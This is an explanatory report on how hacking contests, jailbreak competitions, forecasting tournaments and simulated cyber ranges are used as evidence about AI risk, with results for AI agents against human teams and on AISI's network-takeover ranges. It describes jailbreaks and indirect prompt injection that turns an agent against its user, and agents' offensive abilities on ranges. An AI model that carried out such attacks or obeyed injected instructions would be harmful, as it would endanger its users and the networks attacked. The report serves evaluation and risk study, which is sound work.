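# Competitions and capture-the-flag exercises as evidence about AI risk

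## The four kinds of contest and what a result can be evidence of

Researchers, companies and governments use four kinds of contest to judge how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do. The first is the hacking competition, which security enthusiasts held long before today's AI models existed and which AI systems now enter alongside people. In the second, members of the public try to get an AI model to break its own rules. In the third, forecasters put probabilities on future events, and in the fourth, teams act out an attack on an invented company or electorate. The results appear in companies' safety publications and in government institutes' reports. What a result is evidence of depends on how the contest works and how well its outcome supports conclusions about events outside it.

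### The formats

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which solving a security puzzle reveals a secret string of characters, the flag, that earns points. The organisers plant the weaknesses. *To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) looks back on twenty years of a university team in Berlin and describes two styles of play. In the puzzle style, which players call Jeopardy, every team gets the same challenges, in fields such as cryptography and web security, and has a day or two to solve as many as it can. In the attack/defence style, each team gets its own copy of a machine that runs several flawed services. It must repair its copy without breaking the services while exploiting the same flaws on the other teams' copies. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used a small version of attack/defence for AI agents, which are AI models that can act through software tools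 as well as answer questions. Two teams had identical machines and earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their own services running.

In some contests, entrants try to break a model's rules. Developers train and configure their models to refuse some requests, and an input that gets the help anyway is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that this worries developers more because a harmful project, such as making illegal substances at scale, takes many exchanges with the model. Agents are also open to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, turn it against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) notes that this can happen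 without the user noticing. In one such contest, the public challenge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants attacked anonymous agents in simulated workplaces, and each scenario had a goal for the attacker and written criteria for success.

Organisers of these contests usually publish an attack success rate (ASR), which is successful attacks divided by attempts. The rate depends on what they count as an attempt. If each try has a 10% chance of working, counting ten independent tries at the same goal as one attempt raises the rate to about 65%, with no change in the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons use rates that don't measure the same thing.

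In prediction tournaments, entrants forecast events instead of attacking systems. They might give the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause a billion dollars of damage before a set date, and the organisers score the answers after that date. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in past tournaments, often take part as a comparison group for subject experts.

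Simulated campaigns involve a whole operation rather than a single puzzle. For hacking, they run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising and measuring attacks. According to *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, a range may mix real equipment with virtual machines and imitate the surrounding internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range that imitates a company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an AI model has to progress from initial reconnaissance of that network to full control of it. AISI had earlier relied on adapted public CTF puzzles, which Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says lacked realism, complexity and a proper representation of defenders' monitoring.

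War games and mock influence operations belong here too. In a war game, players act as governments or military staffs and decide turn by turn how to handle a crisis, while a control team works out the consequences. AI systems may be players, advisers or part of the scenario. In a mock influence operation, researchers aim a propaganda campaign at volunteers or an artificial social network and measure whether opinions change. Some of these exercises are only loosely contests, since an exercise on a cyber range may have one attacker and no rival.

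### Why hold a contest

The alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks given to every model. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and for many comparisons they are the better tool. They are a poor test of how a system handles opponents who adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their target, and human entrants do the same, whereas a list of known attacks becomes outdated. Benchmarks also reach saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish them.

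A large field of entrants also helps with elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools and software. Much of that work goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. A single team brings only its own ideas to this work. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite evaluations that reported weak AI performance before other people changed the harness and got far better results on the same test. They propose that many teams compete for a prize to get the most out of a model.

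Human competitors also give a model's result a point of comparison. A minister who has never heard of the relevant benchmark can understand a model's rank among student teams. Anthropic gives this as one reason for entering its Claude models in hacking competitions. It also cites new challenges that cannot have been in the training data and a time limit too short to improve the model partway through. The comparison is becoming harder to interpret, though. Schneider and colleagues write that CTF teams now have to use AI or accept almost no chance of winning, so a 2026 ranking of "human" teams may not be a ranking of unaided people.

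The contests also differ in how clearly they can be scored. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a submitted flag either matches the correct one or doesn't, which leaves little room to dispute the result. In a jailbreak contest, a person or another AI model must judge whether the answer was really harmful, and a war game may have no winner.

### Attempts, success and damage

A simple model connects contests with risk:

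expected harm = number of attempts by real actors × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this three-part product, which comes from established practice in other risky industries. As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt some fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Expected harm is $1 million a year. An AI system that doubles either the chance of success or the number of attempts, while the other stays the same, adds another $1 million a year.

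The calculation has to be done separately for each kind of attack, because the figures for a fraud and an attack on a power grid are very different. A change in one factor can also change another. Criminals adopt methods that work, so a higher chance of success will tend to lead to more attempts.

| Format | What organisers score | Factor it informs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Flags, speed, sometimes services kept running | Chance of success, for separate steps of an attack | Real attempts, damage, usually the victim's security staff |
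| Contests to break a model's rules | Attacks that a judge accepts | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Real attempts, whether the output would be of use, damage |
| Prediction tournaments | Accuracy of stated probabilities | Any factor, or total harm, as a matter of judgement | Direct observation of any factor |
| Simulated campaigns | Steps completed, decisions taken, opinions moved | Chance that a whole operation succeeds, with some indication of damage | Real attempts, and much of how real targets respond |

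The number of real attempts is the hardest factor to learn about from any contest, because entrants attack at the organisers' invitation, legally and perhaps for money. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split this factor into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, and asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change every term in their model. The experts' estimates varied much more for actors, attempts and damage than for the chance of success. Some of this difference arises because a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count has no such limit. Even so, the experts disagreed most about the factors for which hacking and jailbreak contests provide the least evidence.

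Risk assessors also want to know what AI adds to the harm that people would do anyway. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group. An AI agent's rank in a CTF does not measure uplift unless comparable people attempted the same tasks with and without the agent.

### From a score to a claim about harm

Inferring a level of risk from a contest score takes three steps, each of which needs its own assumption: from the score to ability under contest conditions, from that to ability in the field, and from ability in the field to risk.

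Treating a score as evidence of ability under contest conditions assumes that points track the skill in question, which they may not. A team can find a flag through a mistake in the set-up, and a judge can pass an answer that is fluent but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the description of a result (the judge passed this share of these attacks) from the inference that a similar share would succeed more widely, and both from the verdict that one system is safer than another. The data alone support only the description. The inference and the verdict require a threat model, which specifies the attackers' goals and resources, and a judge whose decisions match what an expert would call harmful. The result also depends on how the model is tested, since, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring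 rule changes the measured rate of harm even when the model stays the same.

A contest result is evidence about real attacks only to the extent that it has external validity, meaning that it holds outside the setting in which it was obtained. Some features make a contest easier than a real intrusion. A CTF player knows that there is a flaw to find, and AISI says its own ranges lack active defenders and do not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. Other features make a contest harder, since a criminal has no fixed deadline and can choose the weakest of many targets. Contest results can therefore overstate or understate real-world ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. Only evidence from the field can show how large the gap is for a given contest.

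Inferring harm from ability in the field requires assuming that people with bad intentions will use the ability often enough and against targets that matter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, say that whether attackers adopt a tool depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them run more operations at once, demands little expertise and gets past existing defences. Their example is phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving away passwords or money. Language models write such emails well, but in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no matching surge in reported attacks. They suggest that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck.

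Even if each step in an argument has support, the conclusion may not. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how two sound studies can use a term such as "the model" for different things. Suppose one study finds that a model in an expert-built harness solves hard CTF puzzles, and another finds that novices do better at a security exercise when they can use a chatbot. These findings don't establish that novices can now break into companies, because the novices never had that harness and neither study involved a company.

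### What successes and failures prove

A success proves that something can be done. A failure shows only that these people, with this effort, did not do it.

A success gives a lower bound on an AI system's ability, meaning a level the system is known to reach, while an upper bound is a level it does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers elicited everything a model can do. A model that fails a task may later succeed with a better harness or further training.

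The lower bound applies under the contest's conditions. After Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges, AISI called the model "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. A success on a range can't support a much stronger claim. A success also shows that an attack can work without showing how often it does, since a safeguard that fails once in two tries and one that fails once in ten thousand have both failed. Some attacks work on nearly everything. Kaur notes that if a method beats good and bad safeguards equally often, its results don't help testers tell which kind they faced.

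Using a run of failed attempts to put an upper bound on the success rate takes stronger assumptions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states that the trials must be independent and must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Contest attempts seldom meet these requirements, because entrants learn from their own earlier tries and share ideas with one another. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each adjusted in light of the last, as a single trial. A contest in which no attempt succeeds is also weak evidence about harms that would be rare in any case.

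Barnett and Thiergart allow that, for misuse by people, testers' failure to draw dangerous abilities out of a model is a reason to expect attackers to fail too, provided the testers are better at it than any likely attacker. Testers may have an advantage such as access to a version of the model without safety training. The assumption that testers are better is more believable for amateur attackers than for a state's intelligence service, and the testers' advantage largely disappears if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leak or the developer publishes them.

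Prediction tournaments do not yield lower bounds in this way. A forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens, and separating skill from luck takes many resolved questions. War games do yield modest lower bounds, because players who escalate a crisis show that people in that position might do the same.

When a contest result is used in the risk model, an upper bound on the chance of success limits expected harm only if the number of attempts and the damage are also bounded. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds two rules for combining evidence. A lower bound cannot be used as an upper bound, and a test result cannot inform an estimate of deployment risk without an argument that it generalises. A company breaks both rules if it offers a model's poor CTF score as proof that the model is harmless.

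## Capture-the-flag contests between AI agents and people

In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies whether people could misuse AI systems to do serious damage, opened two hacking competitions to AI agents and gave them the same challenges as human teams. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the study, published the standings and team counts, so readers can check how the headline figures were derived.

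### Palisade's two events

The first event, AI vs Humans, ran for 48 hours on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking practice. It had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. Palisade wanted to make entry easy for agents, so it chose only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) puzzles, which a player can solve without connecting to another machine. It also set the difficulty so that one of its older agents would solve about half of the challenges.

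That agent solved 14 of the 20 challenges, and four of the seven agents solved 19. Speed broke ties, so those four finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. The highest-placed was CAI, from the Spanish company Alias Robotics. No AI team solved the last challenge. Anthropic, which entered its Claude model, says about 14% of the human teams did. That would be about twenty teams, roughly as many as finished ahead of CAI, so that one challenge may explain most of the gap between the agents and the top teams.

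Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box competition held a week later, was a harder test, with 62 challenges that year across a much wider range of fields. Palisade added an AI track, and two AI teams entered four agents. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished 859th, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. CAI might have done better with more time. Its makers say in *Cybersecurity AI*, their review of the agent's 2025 contests, that they stopped it after three hours of a contest that lasted days.

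### Top 5% of whom?

Petrov and Volkov write in their summary that the best agent placed in the top 5% at the first event and the top 10% at the second. Both percentages are the agent's rank divided by the number of registered teams. Many registered teams never solve anything, so the same ranks look less impressive among teams with at least one solve. The same is true of Anthropic's result in the same month at PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students.

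| Event (March 2025) | AI rank | Registered teams | Rank as share | Teams with a solve | Rank as share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 20 | 403 | top 5% | 158 | top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | 8,129 | top 11% | 3,994 | top 21.5% |
| PicoCTF | 297 | 10,460 | top 3% | 6,533 | top 5% |

The most useful denominator would be the number of teams that made a serious attempt, but neither Palisade nor Anthropic reports it. The number of registered teams is too high because it includes people who signed up and never played. Counting only teams that solved at least one challenge gives too low a figure, since it leaves out beginners who tried hard and failed, and the agent beat them too.

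For lower-ranked agents, whether an agent beat most teams can depend on whether the comparison includes teams that solved nothing. The best of Palisade's own agents at Cyber Apocalypse solved 5 of 62 challenges and came 2,496th, ahead of 69% of registered teams but behind 62% of those that solved at least one challenge. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that the agents beat most of their human competitors. That is true of all four Cyber Apocalypse agents when compared with all registered teams, but of only one when compared with teams that solved at least one challenge.

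Organisers and entrants report different numbers of teams for the same contest. For AI vs Humans, Anthropic gives 161 and CAI's makers give 163, while Palisade gives two figures, 403 and 158. Reports can also switch from teams to individuals. Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse outperforms 90% of humans, but the ranking is of teams, which averaged a little over two players each.

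### Contests as elicitation

Palisade offered prizes mainly to draw out the best performance the AI agents were capable of. Petrov and Volkov cite two earlier cases in which evaluators greatly underestimated models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two sets of software-flaw tasks, and Google's Project Zero team raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of practice puzzles, the best reported success rate with GPT-4o was 40%, and a team that included Petrov and Volkov raised it to 92% in five weeks. Those models are now old, but evaluators can underestimate any new model in the same way.

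Palisade's adapted version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 19 of 20 challenges at the first event and 5 of 62 at the second, Cyber Apocalypse. Petrov and Volkov explain in a footnote that the harness could not interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required. The second score alone would therefore badly understate the model's ability.

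The first event is weaker evidence for crowdsourcing than it seems. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, the developer of another agent spent 17 hours, and Palisade only gave Claude Code a prompt suited to CTFs, yet all three solved 19 challenges. Palisade's in-house entry finished one place behind the best outside entry, and the challenges were too easy to show how much the extra work had helped. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for crowdsourcing because an outside team had a working harness and the organisers did not.

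Later experiments help show which parts of a harness matter. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a fixed set of hacking tools and varied only the written guidance, from 55 lines to more than 4,000. Over 180 runs on 15 challenges, the success rate rose from 78% to 87%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agent needed its tools much more than the guidance. The choice of model also matters. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in one harness, with a price limit that excluded expensive ones. On ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, the best model completed only 35% of the intermediate steps. This result fairly reflects how cheap models perform in that harness, but it is a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the strongest models.

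### An hour of whose time?

Petrov and Volkov also used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate the agents' 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that AI completes in half of cases. They borrowed the method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had applied it to software engineering. Hack The Box measures the human time for each challenge as the median time participants take from first opening it to submitting its flag. Agents succeed less often on challenges that take people longer, and the horizon is the human time at which their success rate falls to 50%. For the agents of March 2025, it was about one hour.

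The study's summary says that agents "reliably" solve challenges of up to an hour, which is too strong, because an hour is the agents' horizon, the challenge length at which they fail half the time. The estimate also depends on whose times are used. Suppose that a challenge takes the median participant 60 minutes and a top team 20 minutes, and that agents solve it half the time. Their horizon is then an hour by the median participant's time, or 20 minutes by the top team's. Entrants at an open contest range from casual players to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon, counting different shares of the top human teams as the experts. The results stayed within the same order of magnitude, but they could still differ severalfold.

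The human times are also flawed. Only people who submit a flag have a finishing time, so the median leaves out those who gave up, and for the hardest challenges it reflects a small, skilled group. The clock presumably also keeps running while a player sleeps or works on something else. The figure is still a rough measure of the difficulty that agents could handle that spring, but a change from, say, one hour to an hour and a half means little.

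### Fast starts and uneven finishes

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025, and its results varied widely. Claude did well against high-school students at PicoCTF, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges. It solved nothing in the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests in the field, or at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams also scored zero. In a contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved two more and fell to 39th of about 180.

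Claude came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in two student contests in which teams defend a network against live attackers. These ranks are hard to interpret because the attackers in the first contest were less aggressive toward Claude than toward the students, and in the second the students had to protect physical equipment, such as security cameras, that Claude did not.

Some of the ranks also reflect accidents. At AI vs Humans, the researcher responsible was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. In one of the defence contests, Claude never managed to log in to a server that showed every visitor an animated aquarium, because the animation, which a human would have ignored, filled up its working memory. Such accidents add a good deal of noise to a rank from a single event, and a difference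 of ten places between two agents may mean nothing.

In October 2025, the industrial security firm Dragos ran a 48-hour CTF for more than 1,000 teams, with 34 challenges about the systems that control factories and power grids. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that the AI agent CAI was in first place during the eighth hour, solved 32 of the challenges and finished sixth. Its team deliberately stopped it after 24 hours, halfway through the contest. CAI took every available hint, and people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and occasionally guided it, so the contest did not test an agent working alone.

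The report found that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. That average includes one team that took more than 20 hours and still finished second overall. CAI beat the fastest human team to 10,000 points by about ten minutes in five and a half hours, or 3%. Early speed was evidently a poor predictor of the final order. The only challenge that separated the top three teams from CAI was a 1,000-point puzzle that no one else solved.

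Agents have also won outright. The system built by Hugglestone and colleagues competed against human teams in a live contest at Florida State University and came first among more than 30 registered teams, winning by ten points. Its builders say the result shows that the approach is feasible, not that it outperforms experts, which is the right reading of one small event.

The failures of 2025 have become outdated faster than the successes. Claude's two zero scores came from the models of spring 2025. By December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

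### When the target fights back

Unlike the puzzle contests, attack/defence contests have targets that change during play. Alias Robotics made an early attempt to use them to test whether AI is better at attacking or defending. Its study, *Cybersecurity AI*, reports 23 matches in which each team ran one attacking and one defending agent for 15 minutes, with every agent on the same Claude model. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54% of the 46 team runs, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28%. Defence was much less successful under stricter definitions. Only 24% of teams made a repair and kept all their services available, and only 15% also kept the opponent out.

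The researchers conclude that the defender's advantage disappears under realistic conditions. But they compare only 13 successful attacks with 11 successful defences, which is too few to show that the two sides are equal. The tasks also weren't equally hard, because defenders began with full control of their own machine while attackers had only an address. Most matches produced little action, with 12 of the 23 ending in draws and only three teams winning by capturing a flag.

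A much larger study appeared in autumn 2026. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes CyberArena. Researchers from several institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, had 12 pairings of a model with a harness play 466 matches. Each match has three 20-minute rounds. A team's score depends equally on capturing the opponent's flags, protecting its own and keeping its services working. Repairs carry over between rounds, so an attack that worked at the start may fail later.

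The researchers also gave the 40 challenges to three of the models as ordinary puzzles, with no defender and two tries at each. All three models solved the same 30. When an opponent was making repairs, the models' capture rates on those 30 challenges were 52%, 37% and 35% by the third round. Because the challenges and models are the same in both conditions, this is some of the best available evidence on how much tests without a defender overstate an attacker's success. The rates can't be applied directly to companies, because the defenders were AI agents that knew an attack was coming, and the fastest typically installed its first repair within two and a half minutes. Few businesses respond that quickly, so an attacker's success rate against them could be well above 52%.

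Speed decided many of the matches. In one match that 机器之心 describes, GPT-5.6 Sol took its opponent's flag in the first minute and repaired its own service soon afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it waited to install all three repairs together in the nineteenth minute, long after it had lost the flag. A puzzle contest would have credited both models with finding the flaw.

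### Teams of people and AI

Most people who use AI for hacking, legally or otherwise, work with it instead of leaving it to run alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an assistant that offered several Claude models and recorded their conversations.

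Before the contest, most participants expected to work through problems step by step with the assistant. Under time pressure, they more often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. They ran the commands it suggested within seconds and almost never rejected one. Users with plenty of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Some people who used AI well scored respectably despite knowing almost nothing about hacking.

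Tang and colleagues also ran 12 autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best would have finished second among the human teams, and its run took about four hours and cost around $95. It used the same family of models as the participants, so the researchers conclude that poor prompting and missing context often held the human teams back more than the model did. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because the agents could act directly on a computer and had up to three attempts at each challenge. When the best agent used a weaker model, its score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100, so a good harness did not make up for the weaker model.

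The study doesn't measure uplift, because participants weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and those with more AI experience may have differed in other ways. Many of the people the agent outscored also had access to the same models, which changes the meaning of its second place.

Hack The Box compared the two groups more directly at its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. Human-only teams and teams running AI agents under human supervision had 72 hours to attempt the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. Across the whole field, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026)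 reports that the best human team completed all 36 challenges and the best AI team completed 32, although the top AI teams worked three to four times faster.

The shrinking advantage suggests that AI helps weaker players most, which matters for risk because there are many more of them. But the evidence isn't strong enough to establish this, because teams chose which side to enter on. People who build an agent for a hacking contest are probably more skilled and committed than the average human entrant. That alone could produce much of the 3.2-fold gap, and it would matter less among elite teams, where everyone is committed.

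### What happens to the human yardstick

A year later the two groups were harder to tell apart. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had accounts set aside for AI agents. Only 54 teams in the whole contest had such accounts, and 33 of them finished in the top 100. Strong teams tend to adopt new tools early, so this doesn't prove that agents caused the high rankings, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that they did. The count probably also understates AI use, because a player can consult a chatbot without registering an account for it.

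Teams also solved challenges sooner in 2026 than in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the competition, down from 26, and the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from two to fifteen. The challenges and the entrants changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much of this is due to AI. But an agent would have had to improve to rank 50th in both years.

An AI entrant reached the finals of the Korean contest Codegate for the first time in July 2026 and came 18th in the general division. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) presents this as a sign that AI has yet to overtake people, but it also says that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. An agent's rank against people who are directing several AI models can mislead, because it doesn't show how the agent would have done against the people alone.

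Both comparisons are useful for judging risk. Ranking AI against unaided people shows whether it could replace skilled attackers, while ranking it against people with AI shows whether a criminal group still gains anything by employing an expert. Organisers can now get the first comparison only by enforcing a ban on AI. EPFL (2026), the Swiss technical university, banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF and held it in person, which preserved an unaided comparison group, though a very small one of ten teams.

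Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, propose separate divisions and argue that organisers should first declare what their contest is for. A contest can welcome AI if its goal is to find the quickest route to a flag, but not if it certifies human skill. Any such rule is hard to enforce online. The researchers, who run a university team at Warwick, asked the organisers of one beginners' contest about their AI policy and were told that language models weren't much help. They later ran their own agent on the contest as an experiment, and the agent solved twenty challenges in under ten minutes.

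### Are puzzle contests obsolete?

*Cybersecurity AI*, written by the makers and sellers of the CAI agent, argues that puzzle-style CTFs are now "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents" and should be replaced by attack/defence contests. Its evidence from 2025 is weaker than this wording suggests. The paper claims first place at Dragos and NeuroGrid. CAI held first place at Dragos for about an hour and finished sixth. At NeuroGrid, it came first among the AI teams, but a human team solved more challenges than any of them. The paper also claims a twentyfold speed advantage over human teams at NeuroGrid, but its results section attributes the slow time in that comparison to a rival AI team.

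Evidence from 2026 supports them better. Besides the 30 CyberArena puzzles that three models all solved, Macaulay and colleagues describe the Swiss contest Insomni'hack, where the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes, which was too large for the tools, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required players to persuade the organisers in person. Organisers can therefore keep making puzzles that AI fails, but difficulties like these reveal little about whether a model could break into a company, so a low score on such a contest should offer little reassurance.

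Attack/defence has its own limitation as a replacement. CyberArena scores are relative, like chess ratings, so models can't saturate the test, but the scores might hardly change if every model became twice as good at both attack and defence. A government that wants to know whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's would have to keep old models in the competition or test new ones against fixed targets. Some contest organisers are changing the subject matter instead. The student contest iCTF added challenges about AI agents in March 2026, according to ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

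Whether puzzles are obsolete therefore depends on the model being tested. They no longer separate the strongest models, and they can't measure how far those models' abilities exceed what the puzzles require. They can still show when a cheaper model, or one whose weights anybody can download, reaches a level previously limited to the leading companies' models. For misuse, the date a downloadable model reaches that level may matter more than the date a leading company's model did, because the developer can't withdraw the ability or monitor its use once people have the weights.

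## Staged cyber attacks on simulated networks and contests on real software

A cyber range tests whether an AI agent can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, which takes human experts anything from hours to weeks. Like an intruder on a company network, the agent has to find out which machines exist, choose one worth attacking, steal login details from it, use those to reach the next machine, and try something else when a step fails. It starts with much less information than a player solving a hacking puzzle, who has one program to examine and knows that it contains a flaw. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which has built harder ranges as models have improved.

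### How AISI builds its ranges

The Last Ones, the range behind AISI's spring 2026 results, is a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network), with weaknesses that experts arranged into a chain of 32 steps ending in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. This estimate is a looser measure of difficulty than Hack The Box's times for its puzzles, which come from people who solved them.

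The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether a model can break in from outside. The problem also certainly has a solution, because the designers planted one.

Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At the developers' list prices, a run that uses the whole budget costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that the strongest model it tested in April 2026 kept improving up to the limit, so when a model doesn't finish a run, the reason may be the budget more than the model's ability.

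Testers need a clean copy of the network for every run, because a model can otherwise build on the progress a different model has made against the same target. This happened in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) from the US think tank RAND, and it saved the second model time and money. SpecterOps, a security firm that designed and built ranges for AISI's research, now sells ranges that customers can run in many copies at once, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

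Ranges have been slower to gain realistic defences. In February 2025, Ghanem described AISI's plans for ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. More than a year later, AISI's ranges still had no defensive tools or active defenders, so models were not penalised for conspicuous attacks. Ranges also usually lack ordinary employees, who might help an attacker by falling for a fraudulent email or hinder one by noticing that a computer is behaving oddly.

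### Which models completed them

| Range | Model | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (planted route) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
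| Zero Energy (no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range.

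OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one model family. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as the earlier version and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

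The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because each version had only ten runs. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive, because no model had passed that range before.

### Steps completed or whole networks taken

AISI scores models on The Last Ones in two ways. It counts the runs in which the model took over the whole network, and it averages the number of steps the model completed across all runs.

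Partial credit and the number of complete takeovers can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose that model A completes all 32 steps in three runs out of ten and stalls after step 8 in the other seven, while model B stops at step 24 every time. Model B scores higher on partial credit, with an average of 24 steps to model A's 15 or so, but only model A completes any takeovers. Which is more dangerous depends on the attacker's aim. A criminal who wants to shut down an entire company needs model A, but one who wants files from a machine halfway along the chain would do better with model B.

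AISI's figures for April 2026 show how much the choice of measure matters even when the models' ranking stays the same. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Three of the ten Mythos runs covered all 32 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of Mythos's six-step lead came from the three completed runs.

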